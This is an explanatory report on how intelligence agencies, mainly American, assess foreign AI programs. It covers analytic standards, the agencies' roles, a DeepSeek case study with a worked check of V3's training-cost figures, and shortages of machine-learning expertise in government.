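# How well can intelligence agencies assess foreign AI programs?

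## What does assessing a foreign AI program involve, and who does it?

Intelligence assessment of foreign AI means judging, for a government, what another country's AI developers can do, what they will soon be able to do and what their government wants from them. In the United States, this is the work of the intelligence community, a group of 18 government organisations that includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates them through the Office of the DNI (ODNI). Most of what these agencies write about AI is secret, and most of the public evidence concerns China.

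An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. In training, the developer feeds in data and the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it roughly indicates a project's scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models by score. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run and test the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access.

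### What officials want to know

An official who asks "how far behind is this laboratory?" may want to know any of five things. Present capability is what the laboratory's models can do today, including models it has not released. Inputs are its chips, data, electricity, money and skilled people. Rate of progress is how quickly its models improve, and whether it is gaining on its rivals. Military or security use is what armed forces and spy services do with the models, which may be much less than the models would allow. Intentions are what the company's leaders, and the state behind them, mean to do next. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the DNI to prioritise foreign AI technologies, their uses and foreign AI policy, a remit wide enough for all five.

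Even the narrowest version of the question has several defensible answers, so an analyst has to choose a measure and say which one it is. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model in June that matches the benchmark scores of an American model released the previous November. Measured by release dates, the Chinese laboratory is seven months behind. But if the American company finished its model four months before releasing it, and the Chinese laboratory waited only one month, the gap between finished models is ten months. If the Chinese laboratory also has a stronger model that it hasn't released, the gap is smaller than either figure.

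### From a request to a finished judgment

Collection is obtaining information, and analysis is working out what it means. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides the work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and says that officers begin by listing what they already know and what they still need to find out. For the laboratory, the things they need to find out might include the size of its newest data centre and the state of its next model.

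Collectors then try to fill the gaps. *The Intelligence Edge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorts their methods into signals, geospatial, human and open-source intelligence. Signals collectors might intercept messages between the laboratory and its chip supplier. Satellite imagery might show new cooling equipment and power lines. An engineer acting as a human source might describe a failed training run. Open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly or commercially available information, would include research papers, job advertisements and any model weights the laboratory has published.

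Each of these yields a report that still has to be analysed. *The Intelligence Cycle*, an older CIA guide with the same title, gives a translated document and a description of a satellite photograph as examples of processed information; analysis begins when someone asks how the pieces fit together, why something is happening and what might come next. This is usually the job of an all-source analyst, who combines secret and public information into a written judgment for officials. For example, the imagery report may establish that a new data centre exists, but the analyst has to decide whether the laboratory is using it to train a new model or to serve existing customers. The two readings lead to different views of how far behind the laboratory is.

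Many questions lead only to a short paper from one agency. A large question may lead to a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most formal product. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside specialists within ODNI, manages these estimates. Senior civilian and military officials or congressional leaders typically request them, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. A national intelligence officer, the council's lead on a subject, writes terms of reference that set the key questions, drafting duties and timetable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the next steps: the officer picks a lead drafter, who may be an outside expert, the National Intelligence Council reviews the draft, experts in the agencies comment on it, and agency representatives meet to discuss the text.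 Readers treat the finished estimate's conclusions as the DNI's official position, though an agency that disagrees can record an alternative view.

Intelligence estimates deal with foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service stresses in *Intelligence Estimates* that they are not net assessments, which directly compare American and foreign capabilities. An analyst can describe a Chinese model from foreign evidence alone, but to estimate how many months it lags behind American models, the analyst also needs to know what American companies have, including what they have not released. Private firms hold most of that knowledge, and it falls outside the usual subject matter of foreign intelligence.

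The official receives the answer as a paper or a briefing, sometimes through the President's Daily Brief. The official often asks a further question in response, and the work starts again.

### Who does what

No single American agency is responsible for assessing foreign AI programs. The CIA collects from human sources and does all-source analysis. The Congressional Research Service (2006) credited it with the broadest analytical coverage and the most analysts of any agency, though that description is now twenty years old. The NSA intercepts communications and other signals. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets satellite imagery, so it is the natural agency to look for new data centres. The DIA serves the military and works alongside technical centres such as the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center and the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center.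 These centres specialise in scientific and technical intelligence, which assesses foreign research, technology and weapons, and would include judging whether a Chinese drone can pick its own targets.

The Energy Department has an intelligence office and can call on scientists at the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The department also has unusual practical experience with AI. Since April 2024, its nuclear security arm and the laboratories have tested the American company Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. But experience testing domestic models for dangerous knowledge does not necessarily enable someone to judge how fast a laboratory in Hangzhou is improving.

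The government's largest pool of people who evaluate frontier models is outside the intelligence community, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests American models by voluntary agreement and has also tested foreign ones. It has no spies or satellites, and it cannot block a model's release. The Asia Society briefing describes the result as an "expertise-authority gap," in which security agencies can assess adversaries and strategic threats but are less well equipped to test models or interpret benchmark results, while the people who do that work every day have little formal authority. The briefing is about the coming talks with China, but the gap also matters for intelligence analysis, because an all-source analyst who wants to know what a benchmark score means may have to ask another department.

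Britain divides the work similarly, on a smaller scale. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) runs human sources, GCHQ collects signals intelligence, and Defence Intelligence, in the Ministry of Defence, does much of the technical and all-source analysis. The Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office agrees assessments for ministers. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science ministry and, like CAISI, is outside the intelligence agencies.

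### How analysts must state what they think

American analysts write under common rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which exist largely because of the badly wrong October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Estimates in the early 2000s, including that one, increasingly stated levels of confidence without defining them, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. Congress responded with a 2004 law that called for checks on analytic quality, including whether analysts properly express uncertainty. The directive followed in 2007, and the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had only technical amendments.

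Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and tell readers when a judgment has changed. When a judgment depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the laboratory example, they might be assuming that the laboratory has no better model in reserve. Analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment just because it might be wrong.

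For likelihood, the directive prescribes seven bands, each with two permitted terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

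An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. It depends on the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. For example, a person who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is even. To keep the two distinct, analysts may not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A proper answer about the laboratory might read: "The laboratory will likely match today's best American models within a year. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on published benchmark scores and one human source."

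The scheme makes a judgment easier to check afterwards, but "likely" covers probabilities from just over 50 percent to 80 percent, and an official might reasonably act differently at the two ends of that range. Confidence also depends on analysts knowing the limits of their own understanding, which is hardest in a field they do not know well.

Jay Clayton, the current DNI, also chairs the Trump administration's AI task force, which creates a new complication for the rule on political independence. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is concentrating on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Clayton therefore oversees judgments about Chinese AI while steering policy toward the American companies that compete with it. Outsiders cannot check whether his two roles have affected any assessment.

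### What a finished product looks like

The closest thing to a public example is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that the agencies prepare for Congress. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says it aims to replace the United States as global leader by 2030. The community also says China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, through its talent pool, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, repeated the ranking to the Senate on 18 March, and her opening statement (Gabbard, 2026) presents it as the community's assessment, not her personal opinion.

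The report's passage on AI gives little information on the five things officials ask about. It gives an intention, a list of inputs and a rank order, but no estimate of the gap between the two countries, no rate at which the gap is closing or widening, and no likelihood term or confidence level for the statements about China. The agencies are more specific elsewhere in the same report. They project that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they write that al-Qa'ida "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. In the 2025 edition, as quoted in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, the agencies did attach a likelihood to a judgment about Chinese AI, writing that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. On the directive's scale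 that means at least 95%, but the judgment is about whether the strategy exists, not whether it will succeed.

The public text may not reflect the classified one well. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers further information in a classified setting, which may include a careful estimate of the gap. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether such an estimate exists or how good it is.

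### Which decisions depend on the answer

Export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, depend above all on judgments about inputs. An official considering stricter controls needs to know how many chips Chinese laboratories have, how good the domestic substitutes are and whether a lack of chips is what holds the laboratories back. If a shortage of skilled people holds them back more, stricter controls will cost American sellers money without delaying the laboratories much.

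The size of the gap also affects how fast the United States should develop AI. Suppose American companies lead by eighteen months and the government wants a six-month pause for safety work. If Chinese progress continues unchanged, the pause cuts the lead to twelve months. If the lead is only three months, the same pause turns it into a three-month deficit. People who agree entirely about the dangers of AI can disagree about the pause because they estimate the gap differently.

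Negotiators, by contrast, need assessments to judge what a Chinese concession is worth and, later, whether China is keeping its word. AI talks were among the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. An earlier channel, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society briefing attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without the backing of institutions that had both technical skill and authority over frontier models.

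A proposal for deterrence places the heaviest demand on intelligence agencies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a situation in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by physical attack on data centres. The threat works only if the rivals can see the project and tell how close it is to success. They may attack a nuclear-armed power over an ordinary commercial model if they overestimate the project, or act too late or not at all if they underestimate it.

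Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count this dependence among their main concerns about the idea. They argue that such a standoff stays stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and can actually disrupt them. They think both conditions probably hold today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. The arrangement also requires an odd level of security at the laboratories, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let foreign governments follow the laboratories' progress.

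## Why is machine learning hard for government analysts to judge, and what did DeepSeek show?

Machine learning, the technique of training programs on data, has several features that make it harder to assess than a missile or a submarine. For example, satellite imagery can reveal a new data centre, but not the software choices that let one laboratory train a far better model there than another could. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of two models, in December 2024 and January 2025, is the best public test of how well the US government copes with these difficulties.

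### Where the usual methods fall short

Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which leave little to photograph or intercept. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, calls an idea that gives the same result with less computation a "compute multiplier". He writes that every leading laboratory regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about two and very occasionally one of about ten. He guesses that such improvements cut the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold each year. An analyst who counts a laboratory's chips correctly but uses a two-year-old rule for turning chips into capability could be wrong by a factor of up to sixteen.

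One of DeepSeek's advances shows why progress in machine learning can be hard to detect. While a language model answers a question, it keeps a store of intermediate results in memory, and the store grows with the conversation. DeepSeek's researchers found a way to compress it. *DeepSeek Debates*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), puts the saving at about 93 percent per query. DeepSeek published the method, but if it hadn't, a foreign intelligence service would have needed the code, an indiscreet message or an engineer who talked about it, because nothing changed on the outside of any data centre.

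The people who build models also have a lot of tacit knowledge, skill that comes from doing a job and is hard to put in writing. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions that the training run had no irrecoverable loss spikes and that the engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error during training, and it can waste days of work on thousands of chips. Someone who has dealt with loss spikes in a large run can judge how much skill the claim implies, or whether to believe it, but a China specialist with no technical background probably can't.

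Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies technology and national security, said on a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that much of the ability to build AI models is "right inside people's heads." Her research assistant found details on 201 of the 223 contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers. More than half had never trained outside China. An agency trying to judge how good these people are will find few former professors or colleagues in America to ask.

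New models also arrive faster than agencies can write and review a long report. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026 and replaced the smaller one in July, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes, and V4.1 Flash followed in September. If the National Intelligence Council had started an estimate of DeepSeek's abilities in late April and finished it five months later, its account of the smaller model would have been two versions out of date. Short papers take less time, but they get less of the review meant to catch mistakes.

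Agencies also have to decide which organisations to study. Scientific and technical intelligence developed around weapons laboratories and defence ministries, but DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. High-Flyer used its own money because outside investors saw no business model. An analyst who noticed the chip purchase in 2021 could reasonably have assumed it was for trading. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a continuing dispute over whether the Chinese state subsidises or controls the company. An agency that waits for proof of a military or state connection before studying such a firm will start late.

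### Models that nobody outside can use

Even complete knowledge of public models would leave a gap, because a laboratory's best model may be unreleased. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, and some discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

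The article doesn't measure the gap in months or benchmark points. Some of the gap is visible in results, such as an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An analyst in Beijing who relied on public benchmark scores would underestimate American AI. An American analyst studying China has the same problem and less help, because two dozen employees of Chinese laboratories are unlikely to describe their employers' secret models to a reporter.

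If companies start keeping their best models in house, benchmark scores will measure only the models they choose to sell, which would make it harder for each side to tell whether the other is ahead.

Published reports do sometimes contain hints of unreleased models, though. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, discloses that DeepSeek improved V3 through distillation, training it on the outputs of a model from a "DeepSeek-R1 series." A reader who understood that passage could have known weeks before R1's release on 20 January 2025 that DeepSeek was working on a strong reasoning model.

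### What there was to see before the shock

V3 was a general-purpose language model. R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and gets rewards for correct answers, so it learns to reason at length before replying. Epoch AI, an American research group that measures AI progress, judged R1 roughly equal to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at about a thirtieth of the price to users. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

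DeepSeek had been operating openly. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article on a national security news site, cites admiring profiles in the Chinese press from as early as 2023, which described the company's pursuit of human-level AI and the floor area of its office. In mid-2024 its V2 model set off a price war among much larger Chinese firms, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. That July the founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his strategy at length in a Chinese-language interview. DeepSeek claimed in its job advertisements to have access to tens of thousands of AI chips. Patel and colleagues had been writing about the company for months.

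Hindsight makes this trail look clearer than it was, as the Cipher Brief article concedes. The article suggests that analysts could have started with Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in vouchers for computing. That would still have left them with a great many AI firms to search. V2 was a much better clue, because it came with a published description of the memory-saving method and forced richer competitors to cut their prices. By the summer of 2024, analysts therefore had a specific reason to pick out DeepSeek.

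### Who was surprised, and what remains secret

Trump's press secretary described DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" for the American AI industry, and Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that the National Security Council was examining it. Trump seemed blindsided by the Chinese AI service's sudden rise (Meyer, 2025). Senior officials from the outgoing Biden administration also said they were surprised, according to the Cipher Brief article. A writer in the newsletter From the New World recalled never hearing DeepSeek mentioned in Washington during 2024, and estimated that technical common knowledge takes about two years to reach the city.

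Zegart says that DeepSeek surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but not the AI faculty at Stanford, who had followed it for a couple of years. She doesn't say how she knows about the CIA. Chip Usher, who works on intelligence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, told The Cipher Brief that he had not seen the current reporting but would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a major breakthrough.

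Both Usher and the Cipher Brief article infer what the agencies knew from how policymakers and the market reacted, which is weak evidence. R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, so his officials had been in office for a week when the market fell and may have read very little of what the agencies had written. Some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, which shows that people in government knew of the company but not that anyone had analysed it. The public record doesn't show whether the agencies missed DeepSeek, noticed it but underrated it, or sent a warning that nobody read, and each of these failures would call for a different remedy.

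### Was there anything to warn about?

Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's impact caught Washington off guard even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was well known. As a result, Fist argued, officials first reacted to DeepSeek's own account of its abilities, without any independent analysis to compare it with. He compared this to 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Washington had expected. In the same set of Cipher Brief interviews, Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, suggested that one cause was that many national security officials still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" thief of other people's technology and overlooked its real innovation.

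Amodei replies that outsiders misread an ordinary result. He argues that if costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as a year-old American one should cost about a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models, a gap equivalent to about a twofold difference in computing power. Together, these two factors mean V3 could cost an eighth as much as its American rivals and still be on trend. He compares it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's $5.6 million was between about a quarter and a ninth of the price.

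The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. The fourfold rate is Amodei's guess, and his team's 2020 estimate, which covered only algorithms, was 1.68 times a year. At that older rate, V3 would have been ahead of the trend. Fist reckoned that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier, but a fourfold annual decline would have cut costs by a factor of only about 2.5 in that time. Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, and Amodei declined to give the number. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls.

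Amodei does accept that one thing was new, namely that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings. OpenAI's forecast was likewise wrong only about who would catch up. Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told officials at the National Security Council and elsewhere that it was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handled the company's ties with national security officials (Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek caught up after five months, but OpenAI had expected another American laboratory to do so.

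So the agencies had something to warn about, though it was less dramatic than the headlines. In a good assessment in December 2024, analysts would have warned officials that a Chinese laboratory was about to match a leading American reasoning model, that it would publish its model for anyone to download, and that the price would sound more shocking than it was.

### Checking DeepSeek's numbers

A trained analyst could have tested the price claim in a few minutes. The V3 report states how much text the model learned from, how large the model is and how long the chips ran, and these figures must be consistent with each other.

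Start with size. V3 has 671 billion parameters, another word for weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. This means that it consists partly of many specialised blocks and uses only a few of them at a time, so only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, a word or piece of a word. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For each token, each active parameter needs about six arithmetic operations: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. The training compute is therefore:

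6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main stage of training, called pre-training, took 2.664 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. At 3,600 seconds an hour, that comes to about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Dividing gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 designed for China under the 2022 export rules. No chip reaches its rated speed in a real training run, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pre-training normally achieves 15 to 35 percent of the rated speed. The rated speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, and DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format,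 which runs faster than the usual 16-bit one.

| Rated speed used for comparison | Operations per second | Share DeepSeek achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 35% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, on Epoch AI's assumption about the chip's design | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the 16-bit speed | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |

All three results are within the normal range, so the claim is plausible. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips provide about 49,000 chip-hours a day, so the run would take 54 days, which is consistent with the report's "less than two months." Epoch AI did a version of this calculation in January 2025 and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Its analyst instead thought 23 percent was unimpressive and wondered why the run had cost so much. The likely reason is the mixture-of-experts design, which forces chips to exchange huge amounts of data.

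The check would have caught a crude lie. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the chip-hours, each H800 would have had to run faster than its maximum speed. But the check would have given the same result if DeepSeek had used twice the tokens and twice the chip-hours it reported. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but as Amodei notes, nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the number of tokens. However, 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a model of V3's size, which is evidence against such a lie.

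The calculation is also easy to get wrong. An analyst who didn't know about mixture-of-experts models might have used all 671 billion parameters, which gives about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a speed per chip at least three times the highest rating in the table. Based on that mistaken result, the analyst would have told the White House with some confidence that DeepSeek was lying.

### What $5.6 million leaves out

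DeepSeek reached its figure of $5.576 million by adding two short later stages of training, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and multiplying by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In the next sentence of its report, DeepSeek warns that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips, which it assumes were rented. Patel and colleagues compare treating it as the full cost to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

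Their own estimates are much higher. They believe DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The final V3 run would have used about 4 percent of them. Amodei thought 50,000 such chips would cost around $1 billion, which would put DeepSeek's total spending fairly close to that of the big American laboratories.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
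|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Rental value of chip time for the official V3 training run | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| More than $500 million | Investment in AI chips | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1 billion | 50,000 Hopper chips, if the reported number is right | Amodei |
| About $1.6 billion | Total capital spending on servers | Patel and colleagues |

These outside figures also deserve some suspicion. Amodei took the number of chips from SemiAnalysis. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites Patel for a lower figure of at least 20,000. These seemingly separate sources rely largely on one firm's estimates, a problem intelligence analysts learn to watch for. The details also change in the retelling. Amodei had to correct his own interviews, in which he called all 50,000 chips H100s. Mok writes that they were all H800s and cost $50 million, or $1,000 each,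 but Amodei's figures imply about $20,000 each.

One outside estimate can now be partly checked. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek's papers that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million, and warned that the true figure could be higher or lower. DeepSeek later reported in the journal *Nature* that it had spent $294,000, using 512 H800s, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. If DeepSeek's number is right, the estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.4. That error is large, but tolerable for an official trying to tell whether the cost was in the hundreds of thousands or the hundreds of millions of dollars.

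Commentators in Washington quickly began using the cost figure in policy arguments. Rush Doshi, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025), sorted them into "downplayers," who suspected a covert supply of chips, and "hypers," who thought DeepSeek had shown export controls to be a mistake. The figures give little support to either view. The official V3 run needed only 2,048 H800s, which American rules had allowed companies to sell to China until October 2023, so it did not require a hidden stock of chips. But the run came after years of research on a much larger number of chips, so it doesn't show that a laboratory can reach the frontier with only 2,048.

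### DeepSeek's standing in 2026

V4 caused much less alarm than R1 had. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek itself put the model "3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, though the gap felt larger to ChinaTalk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that DeepSeek compared V4 to American models about half a year old. CAISI tested V4 and estimated the lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

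Technical readers had given much the same estimates a year earlier. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind in January 2025, Amodei seven to ten months and Fist about eight. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) opened its report on DeepSeek by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who thought the American lead was closer to three months than to the 18 some in the industry claimed. By the technical estimates, DeepSeek had roughly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but showed little sign of catching up.

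Later in 2026 the measures diverged. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, gives V4.1 Flash 81.1 points on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The 3 percent gap was down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. In late October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, had come within three points of the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, and that DeepSeek ranked second in a cybersecurity test. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

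These reports conflict less than they seem to. A 3 percent gap in scores can represent a few weeks' progress or most of a year's, depending on how fast scores rise near the top of the scale, where good models tend to cluster. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. All the figures compare public models, so they omit any models that the American companies or DeepSeek had not released.

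### Which mistakes training would have prevented

Some of the errors of January 2025 came from misunderstanding the technical evidence. Someone with experience of training models would not have compared the cost of one DeepSeek run with the billions that American companies spend in total. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wondered whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it claimed. A small team could have tested this, because the weights were free to download. Even the Cipher Brief article that faults the agencies credits DeepSeek with "a novel computing paradigm," although Epoch AI found that the company had built up most of the ingredients gradually during 2024.

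Other questions needed different skills. In 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. An engineer could not tell from V3's weights whether either claim was true. The evidence is in shipping records, company registers, intercepted messages and human sources. The same is true for DeepSeek's total stock of chips, and largely for whether it had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

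Technical skill also doesn't help analysts assess a company that nobody has asked them to follow. The Stanford computer scientists had been reading DeepSeek's papers, so they weren't surprised, and Amodei writes that Anthropic noticed V3 a month before the market did. OpenAI had as much machine learning expertise as any organisation in the world, but it still expected an American laboratory to be the first to catch up with it.

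## How short are the agencies of people who understand machine learning?

No American intelligence agency publishes how many of its analysts understand machine learning, so outsiders can't measure any shortage. Official reviewers have repeatedly reported one since 2019, but most were studying whether the government could buy, build and use AI. An agency can do all of that well and still misjudge a Chinese AI lab.

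### Which skills the work needs

People who "know AI" may have any of three different skills. Tool use means using AI programs well, for example by having one translate and summarise a hundred Chinese papers. Research literacy means being able to read those papers, tell which results are new and check whether the numbers make sense. Training experience means having built large models and dealt with training runs that failed.

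The DeepSeek case called for all three, and also for skills that have nothing to do with machine learning.

| Task | Skill it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Searching thousands of Chinese articles and job advertisements for firms worth watching | Tool use, plus knowledge of China |
| Seeing that V2's method of saving memory was important | Research literacy |
| Checking V3's claimed cost against its size and chip-hours | Research literacy |
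| Judging whether a training run without serious loss spikes is believable | Training experience |
| Estimating what a laboratory could build next year with 50,000 chips | Training experience |
| Tracing restricted chips through shell companies | Investigation, intercepts and human sources |

Agencies can probably train their own staff to read machine learning papers. They already employ mathematicians, physicists and engineers, many of whom could learn within months if their managers gave them the time.

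The agencies can't teach experience in training models the same way, because people acquire it on thousands of chips that the agencies mostly don't have. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in "a handful of companies" and that the government is trying to catch up. It also says that private firms own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States. The report covers the federal government as a whole and doesn't examine the intelligence agencies separately.

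A few dozen people with experience training models might be enough for an agency to follow the small number of Chinese laboratories that work near the frontier. That makes the shortage easier to fix than the general shortage of programmers, but it also means that a handful of resignations could do serious damage.

### What official reviewers found

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence published the most detailed public review of the agencies' work on China, *The China Deep Dive*, in September 2020. Over more than a year, its staff interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours, examined thousands of assessments and visited facilities at more than a dozen agencies and offices. The committee concluded that the intelligence community had not adapted enough to a rising China and to changing technology, partly because it had spent two decades concentrating on terrorism.

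Much of what the committee found about the workforce is redacted. One finding reads "There is [redacted] familiarity and expertise on China issues", which hides how much expertise there is. The recommendations suggest there wasn't enough. The committee wanted agencies to build up groups of officers who specialise in China, expand mentoring for new China analysts and consider retraining counterterrorism staff. Its public findings on AI cover the use of AI in intelligence work and don't include a count of people able to judge Chinese models.

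The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, was blunter. In 2019 it found a "major deficit" of AI knowledge in the government workforce, according to its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). In its March 2021 final report, it described an "alarming talent deficit" in both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of that report, calls the deficit the greatest obstacle to the country being ready for AI by 2025.

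As evidence of scarcity, the chapter compares more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new computer science graduates from American universities. Those figures cover the whole economy. They help explain why the government can't easily hire tens of thousands of software engineers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the CIA could find thirty people who have trained language models.

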